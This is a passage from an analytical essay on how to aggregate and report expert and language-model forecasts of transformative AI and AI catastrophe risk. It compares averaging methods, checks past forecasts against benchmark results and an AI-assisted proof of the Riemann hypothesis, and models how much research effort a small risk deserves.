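The HLMI row can also be used to check the constant-chance rule, which gave 65% for late 2051 from the 2024 round. Applied to the 2023 round, the rule would reach 80% in 2079, but the survey's own curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110. Late 2051 is one and a half times as far away as the 2024 round's 50% date. The matching point on the 2023 curve is 2059, where a straight line between the 50% and 80% points gives 56% and the real curve is probably somewhat higher. If the 2024 curve has a similar shape, the chance of HLMI by late 2051 is closer to 60% than to 65%.

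### Five answers and four averages

The catastrophe question needs no curve because each expert gives one probability for the deadline. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. The trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest answers and averages the rest, is 5.3%.

For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root:

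(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.0358

Odds of 0.0358 to 1 equal a probability of 3.5%. The last two columns of the table show the effect of changing one extreme answer.

| Average | Original answers | If 0.1% becomes 1 in a million | If 50% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

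The mean is exactly right if one of the five experts has the correct probability and nobody knows which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that decisions should be based on probabilities rather than odds. For a planner who cares about a 1% risk, the possibility that the more worried of two experts has good reasons matters more than whether the other says 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

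The mean also ensures that the combined probabilities add up to 100% when each expert's do. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A survey that asks separately about catastrophe from misuse, catastrophe from loss of control and no catastrophe could have the same problem. Analysts can rescale the results to add up to 100%, as a commenter on the essay suggests, but the estimate for one event then depends on whether the survey also asked about the others.

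A single high answer can dominate the mean. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points. If that person meant "I don't know", most of the estimate is noise, and noise biases any mean near zero upward. Another commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. Their mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem worth buying.

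A reply to that comment describes a case in which the same ten numbers should lead to the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate how likely someone is to catch, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine estimate from the length of the sequence that the chance is tiny. The tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Because the numbers are identical in both cases, an analyst can't use a formula to distinguish them and has to read the reasons people gave.

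The geometric mean of odds treats a very low answer as a sign that the person knows something. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this by simulating experts who look at the same unfolding evidence at different times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. In this simulation, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the ordinary mean. Commenters also report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, both the geometric mean of odds and the median do better than the mean on individual yes-or-no questions.

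That record counts in its favour, but it comes from forecasters who get feedback on their predictions, and nobody gets feedback on predictions of an AI catastrophe by 2051. As the table shows, if one expert moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the result falls to about a quarter of what it was, even if the other four change nothing. It falls by the same amount whether the expert has an excellent reason for the change or picked the new number arbitrarily.

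The geometric mean of odds fails if any answer is exactly 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% makes the product infinite, and if the sample contains both, the product is undefined. For this reason, Adamczewski could not use the method on the AI Impacts forecasts.

A common fix is winsorizing, which replaces answers beyond some limit with the limit itself. If the lowest of the five experts had said 0%, a floor of 1% would give a combined estimate of 5.4%, a floor of 0.1% would give 3.5%, and a floor of 1 in a million would give 0.9%. The analyst's choice of floor alone would change the estimate by a factor of six. Adamczewski found that for the AI Impacts forecasts, the mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. He considers this extreme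 trimming, and it certainly is for anyone interested in tail risks. It is better to ask people who answer 0% whether they mean impossible or just very unlikely.

The median is little affected by extreme answers, including zeros, and describes the middle of the group accurately. But it would still be 5% if the two highest answers were both 90%, and a planner would want to know about answers that high. The trimmed mean is a compromise that works well when answers are roughly symmetrical, which they rarely are for small probabilities. Dropping the lowest of the five answers, 0.1%, removes almost nothing from their sum, while dropping the highest, 50%, removes three-quarters of it. Trimming therefore lowers the estimate, by an amount that depends on how much the analyst chooses to trim.

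These averages are all wrong if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and both end at 25%. Each piece divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, which gives 10%. If both people had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and watch the same systems, so their evidence overlaps heavily, and averaging their answers is more sensible than multiplying their changes in odds.

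For a large survey of AI risk, the mean is the better starting point for a decision, and the median better describes what respondents think. A team that uses the mean should check how much of it comes from answers of 50% and what reasons those respondents gave. The geometric mean of odds is more useful for a small panel whose members have explained their low numbers to one another. The team should choose an average before it sees the data, because the averages can differ by a factor of four, which is enough to let the team pick the result it wants.

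### Giving more weight to better forecasters

All four averages weight each expert equally. The best-known alternative, Roger Cooke's Classical Model, weights experts by how well they do on test questions. According to Hanea and colleagues, these questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers either already know the true values or will learn them before the study ends.

For each test question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5% quantile, nine between the 5% and 50% quantiles, nine between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and one above the 95% quantile. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the pattern by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 6,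 4, 4 and 6 scores about one in a million.

Cooke's method weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organisers scale the remaining weights to add up to one. The overconfident expert would have practically no influence, even with an impressive publication record.

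The choice of weights can change a small probability a lot. If the expert who said 0.1% got 40% of the weight and the other four got 15% each, the mean of the five answers would fall from 13.2% to 9.9%. If the expert who said 50% got the 40% instead, the mean would rise to 22.4%.

Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts unequally is worth the effort. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights often, but not always, do quite well against more sophisticated methods. Critics of unequal weighting doubt that anyone can measure stable differences in skill between experts. Hanea and colleagues think past performance can be a useful guide, but they advise against basing weights on anything else, such as citations or experts' ratings of themselves.

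The main difficulty for a 25-year forecast is finding suitable test questions. The organisers need answers soon, so most questions would have to concern the next year or so, like those in the tournament that Hanea and colleagues analysed. Someone who can predict next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into how fast hospitals or builders will adopt robots over two decades. Questions about history can cover longer periods, such as how many years electric motors took to spread through factories, but some experts will know the answers, and recalling them is a different skill from forecasting. No test question closely resembles forecasting a catastrophe.

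Twenty questions with three values each would also take far longer than a 15-minute survey allows, so performance weighting is more practical for a small panel than for a survey of thousands. A panel that tries it should publish the weighted and unweighted estimates together so readers can see how much the weights matter. If the estimates are far apart, readers also need to know which experts caused the difference and whether the test questions were relevant to AI in 2051.

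### What to publish besides the headline

The extinction answers from December 2024 had a median of 10%, but Hanania reports that the middle half ran from 1% to 25%, a 25-fold range. The summary "Experts say there's a 10% chance" is accurate only about the median respondent. A group can have a median of 10% even when only one member believes it, as with answers of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 40% and 60%.

Hanania's conclusion that "the field can't agree on anything" slightly overstates the disagreement. About three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, so most of them agree that the risk is not negligible. A fair headline would show the range of views by reporting that half of the respondents said 10% or more, a quarter said 25% or more and a quarter said 1% or less.

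The choice between median and mean can affect how much concern appears to have grown, as well as how high it appears to be. The median answer to the general extinction question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2%, the 2023 figure that Kestin and Soares cite, to the 18.3% that Portfolio reports.

For small risks, the team should also show every answer on a logarithmic axis, with the zeros in a separate bar at the side. Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.1% to 100% and were spread fairly evenly on such an axis. Answers spread this way don't cluster around their average. For arrival dates, where most probabilities are neither tiny nor close to 100%, an ordinary axis is easier to read.

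Results for each version of a question belong next to the headline estimate, not in an appendix. In the 2023 round, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51%, depending on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Readers also tend to repeat whichever result they notice first. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a forecast for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, one gave both, and none gave only the full automation forecast, which was much later.

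Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to the two questions, so that there is only one result to quote. Alternatively, a team could report both results in the same sentence, which makes it harder to quote one without the other. Adamczewski also makes a suggestion that is a clear improvement, which is to report two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, because a single 50% date hides how uncertain the forecast is.

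An interval needs a label for the kind of uncertainty it covers. Analysts often estimate sampling error with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the 1,489 extinction answers from 2024 have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, the interval extends only about one point either side of their mean of 18.2%.

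Readers can easily mistake such a narrow interval for agreement among experts. Grace and colleagues warn that their 2023 interval was narrower than the 2022 one because more people had answered, not because their views had converged. Adamczewski calculated that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he leaves out the bootstrap interval and shades the middle half of the curves. In that half, the chance of automation by 2048 ranges from 1% to 60%.

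Neither kind of band covers the analyst's choice of curve, fitting method and average. To show the effect of these choices, the team can repeat the calculation with every reasonable combination and report the lowest and highest results. For the five answers about catastrophe, that range is 3.5% to 13.2%. It should not have a confidence level, because the methods are not a random sample. The team should report it separately from the sampling error, because more respondents would shrink the sampling error but not the disagreement between methods.

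Other people can check these choices only if they have the anonymised answers and the code. Adamczewski had to write new code for the AI Impacts data because the old analysis depended on running files by hand in an order that nobody had written down. AI Impacts now links to his version from its survey page, so a reader who prefers the median, or who trusts the gamma curves less, can recalculate the forecast.

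## Checking the forecasts against events and other forecasters

A reader can redo the averaging with the data and code, but that doesn't show whether the respondents forecast AI well. Nobody can check an estimate for 2051 yet, but similar groups have made predictions for 2025 and 2026, and AI mostly improved faster than they expected.

The AI Impacts surveys ask about particular milestones as well as HLMI. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and do retail work by 2031. ChatGPT was writing school essays in late 2022, about three years early. The other two dates are still ahead. Todd points to a much larger error in the latest round. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took less than two years.

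The 2054 forecast was off by 28 years, but 2054 was only the date by which respondents put the chance at 50%. Under the constant-chance rule, that implies about a 4.5% chance, or 1 in 22, within the first two years. If the rule roughly describes what respondents believed, their forecast was a bad miss but not an unthinkable one.

Early checks of forecasts about distant dates can also reveal only those that were too late. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054. Questions about a fixed date are a fairer test, because the result can fall on either side of the forecast.

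### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by AI Digest. The first half of the survey was about test scores. AI Digest recruited most respondents through X and its newsletter. Most were junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the AI Impacts respondents did.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
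|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

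The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear danger from its models, which it did. Epoch AI also counts this forecast as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The respondents gave 60% and 65% to similar changes in OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and both also happened. If the three events were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.65, or about 12%. This is slight evidence of underestimation, but none of the three forecasts was clearly wrong.

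The most useful comparison for a 25-year estimate is between respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but was no more accurate. A year of benchmark results couldn't show which group's dates for HLMI were closer to correct.

Todd compared forecasts from more groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd reckons that when they promised something within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

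Some of the clearest misses are in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but the best score was already 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

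Experts also predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, 33% of the set's 15 problems is only five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

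Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he was a panellist and had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, though he includes his own misses. He gave FrontierMath 32% by the end of 2026, while his revenue forecast of $225 billion looks too high. Most forecasters, he notes, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The record so far therefore gives more support to earlier dates for AI capabilities than to earlier dates for a transformed economy.

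### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Between August and September 2025, the LEAP panel asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or "substantially assist" in solving one. Their median forecasts, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving at most about 30%.

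On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean community certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

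The question has not resolved yet, so it is too early to mark the 81% group right and the 30% group wrong. Its rules have two parts, the first of which concerns AI's role. If humans took part in the solution, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution is original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The proof should pass this test easily. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

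The second part is harder. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports by the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only if it has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

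On this reading, the institute can't accept the proof before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be no. The answer for 2030 depends on how soon the proof is published and how quickly mathematicians understand it. In the only case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the prize. A similar delay would put the prize for the Riemann hypothesis at about 2034, too late for the 2030 question but early enough for 2040.

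In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute treats the announcement as historic but stands by the principles behind its rules, which are correctness and wide acceptance based on understanding. Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but no human fully understands it yet, and the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Someone could argue that the December statement is already a credible report of a solution, since the question doesn't mention the prize, and that the answer for 2027 would therefore be yes. The panel's organisers will have to choose between the two readings.

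Their choice will change who looks like a good forecaster. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls it "woefully off", because AI solved a problem well before then. But his 7% will earn an excellent score if the answer for 2027 is no. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, not because he doubted AI. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. Someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics could also have given 2% for 2027 and would get the same score for that year.

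If the 2040 question resolves as yes, a forecast of 81% will have a squared error of 0.04 and one of 30% will have 0.49. The difference in errors makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, so a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should, after this one event, weight them only 73 to 27 in favor of the first.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the scores. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. One doubter quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. Others argued that language models would need an entirely new design to do this kind of work. That argument has failed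 regardless of how the question resolves, because Claude is a language model. The doubters who pointed to the institute's slow procedures may still be right.

A different definition of AI's role could give the opposite answer for the same proof. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts a problem as solved only if an AI system "operating independently" solves it and the solution appears in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof would probably not count, even after publication, because Alpöge took part in the work.

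### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best source for comparing forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about extinction, because the same people answered questions about both. It ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups. In the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made others more accurate, so participants had a reason to persuade the other side with good evidence.

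Even so, the two groups' median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 stayed far apart, at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Some participants later complained that many of their teammates hardly took part and that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Others thought the experts were an unusual sample, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. The background material may also have anchored people, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were exactly 5%.

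By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
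| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The four questions are not independent tests, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and that explains most of the table. If they count as a single test, the results favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would put that advantage at about 65 to 1.

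The experts also had no advantage on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the climate experts did so by more. They predicted that facilities would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts simply expect rapid change in their own field, so they seem skilled at forecasting when change is rapid but overoptimistic when it is slow. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

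Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the existing trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change formula did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also score well on AI catastrophe every year until one happened, so a forecast can score well on rare events and still be useless. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts did improve accuracy a great deal, which is some support for combining experts' answers.

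### From short-run accuracy to extinction

The more accurate participants did not agree about extinction, so a planner cannot simply adopt their estimate. The correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk the institute examined, so the tournament gives no reason to favor either 0.38% or 3% over the other. This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, because with only 38 questions, luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score and would hide a modest correlation.

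The experts' forecasts of AI capabilities were more accurate, but this doesn't show that they were right to be more worried about extinction. Someone who has underestimated progress should raise only their estimate for the arrival of transformative AI. The chance of catastrophe after that depends on other things, such as whether people can control such systems and how governments would respond, and an AI's score on a mathematics test is hardly evidence about either.

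In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. They had given AGI by that date a 13% chance. If events persuaded them to raise this to 60% and they changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would rise to roughly 0.6%. Even if they became certain of AGI by 2070, it would rise only to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%, so being wrong about the pace of AI can explain only part of the gap.

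The institute's later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI supports the same conclusion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both sides expected AI to outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Yet their estimates of the risk by 2100 differed by a factor of 250. Participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might bring their estimates closer, but they expected even the best one to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

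Sceptics have one reason to care about faster progress. They gave a 30% chance of a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, not far from the worried group's 40%, so much of the disagreement was about when AI becomes dangerous. If AI is moving faster than the sceptics assumed, some of the danger they had placed after 2100 may belong before it. They would still have to judge how much, because the forecasts that have come due so far don't show it.

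These results give a planner who started at 40% for transformative AI by late 2051 good reason to raise that estimate, though they don't show by how much. Estimates of extinction risk should rise less, and only as far as earlier arrival raises them. Raising them further would require evidence about what powerful systems do once they exist.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The institute's reward for predicting other groups' answers to long-run questions, known as reciprocal scoring, let the organisers pay participants without waiting for 2100.

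The idea is that careful forecasters who are asked to predict other forecasters' answers, and who expect the others to be careful too, will ask what the evidence supports, because the others will do the same. There is some evidence that people who predict others' answers well are also better at short-run forecasting. Nobody knows whether they are also better at forecasting to the end of the century.

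The method fails when a participant knows more than the group or thinks the group is biased. A participant who believes the risk is 20% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.4% should predict 0.4%, and that prediction shows only that the participant understands superforecasters.

In the tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Experts who were good at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to see much less risk than other experts. This is a weak reason to lower an estimate, because knowing the prevailing opinion well doesn't show that the opinion is right, though it may be that better forecasters see less danger.

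### Asking language models

Language models are a new and inexpensive kind of survey respondent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access.

The models' median answer was 10%. 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of the 2023 researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the model named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. More expensive models gave higher estimates, typically about 7% at the bottom of the price range and 13% at the top.

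The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on a set of short-run questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, partly because the superforecasters in the comparison could not discuss or update their forecasts, as they normally would. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Even if the best systems do match superforecasters, the result may not apply to Kauk's models. At least one of those systems searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts, while Kauk's models answered one question from memory, and nobody has a track record on that question.

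The 241 answers also represent far fewer than 241 separate opinions, because developers train models on much the same text, including published surveys and well-known estimates of this risk, and then train them to answer in similar ways. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

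A standard formula shows how little such a crowd may add. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the narrow spread of the answers suggests that it could be high. The same formula applies to human experts who have all read the same papers, though their answers vary five times as much.

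The models' 10% matches the researchers' median from December 2024, but it may not be independent confirmation. AI Impacts published that median only in September 2026, too late for most of these models to have learned it. But they could have learned the 2023 results, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and 10% is also a popular round number in writing about AI risk. As a better test, Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether it still gives a similar answer. Until somebody tries this, a survey team should report models' answers separately and leave them out of the experts' average.

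## Deciding what share of expert effort a small risk deserves

A planner with an estimate of the risk by late 2051 still has to decide how many people should work on it. The simplest argument for assigning some people uses hardly any arithmetic. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) reasons that superintelligence will come sooner or later and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it either, so Chappell concludes, in the words of the essay's subtitle, that *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*.

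Someone who accepts the 1% would find it hard to object to a handful of specialists studying the risk. But the argument doesn't show whether the right number is five people or five thousand. And the 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, which is higher than the chance that it arrives and causes a catastrophe.

The argument also leaves out how much the specialists would reduce the risk, how quickly each additional specialist would add less, and what they would otherwise work on. Some critics have raised the first two points, saying that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on the problem.

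### A model with diminishing returns

Suppose a field divides its working time between risk work, which gets a share y, and everything else, which gets x. The two shares add up to 1, and the total value is

a·ln(x) + p·L·k·ln(y)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the size of the loss, k is how much effort helps and a is how valuable the other work is. The logarithms represent diminishing returns. Each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, so going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200.

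At the best split, one more hour is worth the same in either kind of work, since otherwise it would pay to move the hour. That means a/x = pLk/y, which gives

y = pLk / (a + pLk)

The share depends only on p and the ratio Lk/a. If the loss L is 50 times a and k is 0.1, the ratio is 5. A k of 0.1 means that doubling the effort removes about 7% of the expected loss. A planner who can't judge L or k directly can ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be before half the field should work on it. An answer of 20% implies a ratio of 5, and 2% implies a ratio of 50.

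| Risk | Best share if Lk/a = 5 | People in a field of 10,000 | Best share if Lk/a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 3,333 | 83% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 476 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 50 | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.5% |

Hadshar reports that in the 2022 existential-risk tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, while the median AI expert gave 5%. With a ratio of 5, the model justifies spending 3.5% of the field's time on this risk under the superforecasters' estimate and 20% under the experts' estimate.

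The hardest input to estimate is k, but the MIT panel's report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has some evidence on it. According to IDM, the number of risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when the experts assumed cost-effective mitigation, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts therefore think effort helps, but their estimates of how much it helps are guesses, as are their estimates of the probabilities. They also assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. If they are right, moving researchers into safety work may reduce the risk less than changing what companies and governments do.

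Logarithmic returns are also an assumption, and they may understate what large efforts achieve. Some problems need a single breakthrough that any small team might make. If each of 10 independent teams has a 0.1% chance of making it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. With 100 teams it is 9.5%, so the later teams add nearly as much as the first ones.

The assumption is certainly too generous to very small efforts. Near zero, the logarithm makes the first hour of risk work almost infinitely valuable, so the model never gives a share of zero, however small the risk. Replacing ln(y) with ln(1 + y/s) fixes this. The constant s is roughly the share of time at which returns start to diminish noticeably. The best share becomes

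y = (pLk − as) / (a + pLk)

or zero if that is negative. With s at 1% and the ratio still at 5, a 10% risk gets 33% of the time as before and a 1% risk gets 3.8%, but any risk below 0.2% gets nothing. The case for having at least a few specialists on a very small risk therefore depends on how useful the first few would be.

### How an error in the estimate affects the share

For small risks, an error in the probability causes an almost equal percentage error in the allocation. If p rises by 1%, the best share, y, rises by about (1 − y)%, which is nearly 1% when y is small. Someone who believes the probability is 0.01% but writes 0.1% raises the share almost exactly tenfold. Writing 10% instead of 1% raises it only sevenfold, because as the share grows, risk work takes time from increasingly valuable other work.

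The college graduates' two median estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction were 2% and 1 in 30 million. With a ratio of 5, a field of 10,000 people would assign 909 of them to the risk if it used the 2% median, and one person for about three hours a year if it used the other.

The formula multiplies p, L and k, so an error in L or k matters as much as an error of the same proportion in p. A planner who spends months refining the probability p gains little if the estimate of k could still be off by a factor of ten.

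### Hanson's case for waiting

The model doesn't account for when the work should happen, which the economist Robin Hanson thinks is the main question for a distant problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he accepts that AI will deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, because it will be a large part of the world when it arrives. But people will know more later, and will have more resources if they save now, so early spending needs a special justification. Hanson has said elsewhere that a few people should track any such problem now and tell everyone else if they see it approaching. In the field of 10,000, the basic model assigns about that many people to a 0.01% risk.

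Hanson thinks a field is worth building only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left until people need it. He imagines people in the year 1000 who have to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They could do nothing useful, even by founding a field of nuclear studies.

Hanson's argument also depends on how "lumpy" progress is, or how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it arrives in one unpredictable jump, the chance is about 0.5% every year, and Hanson agrees that this would justify work now. If it takes thousands of small advances, the wait will be within perhaps 10% of 200 years, and the chance for next year is practically zero. He expects small advances because most innovation has worked that way. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic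 field the most-cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations.

Hanson would divide futurists' time among scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood, with extra time for those with extreme consequences. For small risks, the formula gives almost the same division, so his disagreement with people who want a large effort is mainly about the inputs. In 2019 he thought AI was at least a century away and not much worse than other possible futures. He also feared that early alarms would teach the public to ignore later ones.

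One reply is that some of the work can't be hurried. If making AI safe requires solving hard philosophical problems, ten years' warning may be too little, however much money is available. Researchers' time also can't be saved and grown with interest the way money can. Hanson doubts that philosophical work would help much and expects better results once people can study the actual systems.

The warning may also come too late to use. Suppose waiting makes each hour of work g times as effective, but there is a probability q that the warning comes too late. Waiting is then better than acting now if

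g × (1 − q) > 1

If later work is three times as effective, waiting is better unless the warning is more than two-thirds likely to come too late. This is more favourable to Hanson than his critics might expect. But experts can do some work now and leave the rest for later, and waiting doesn't help with work that must be finished before the warning arrives.

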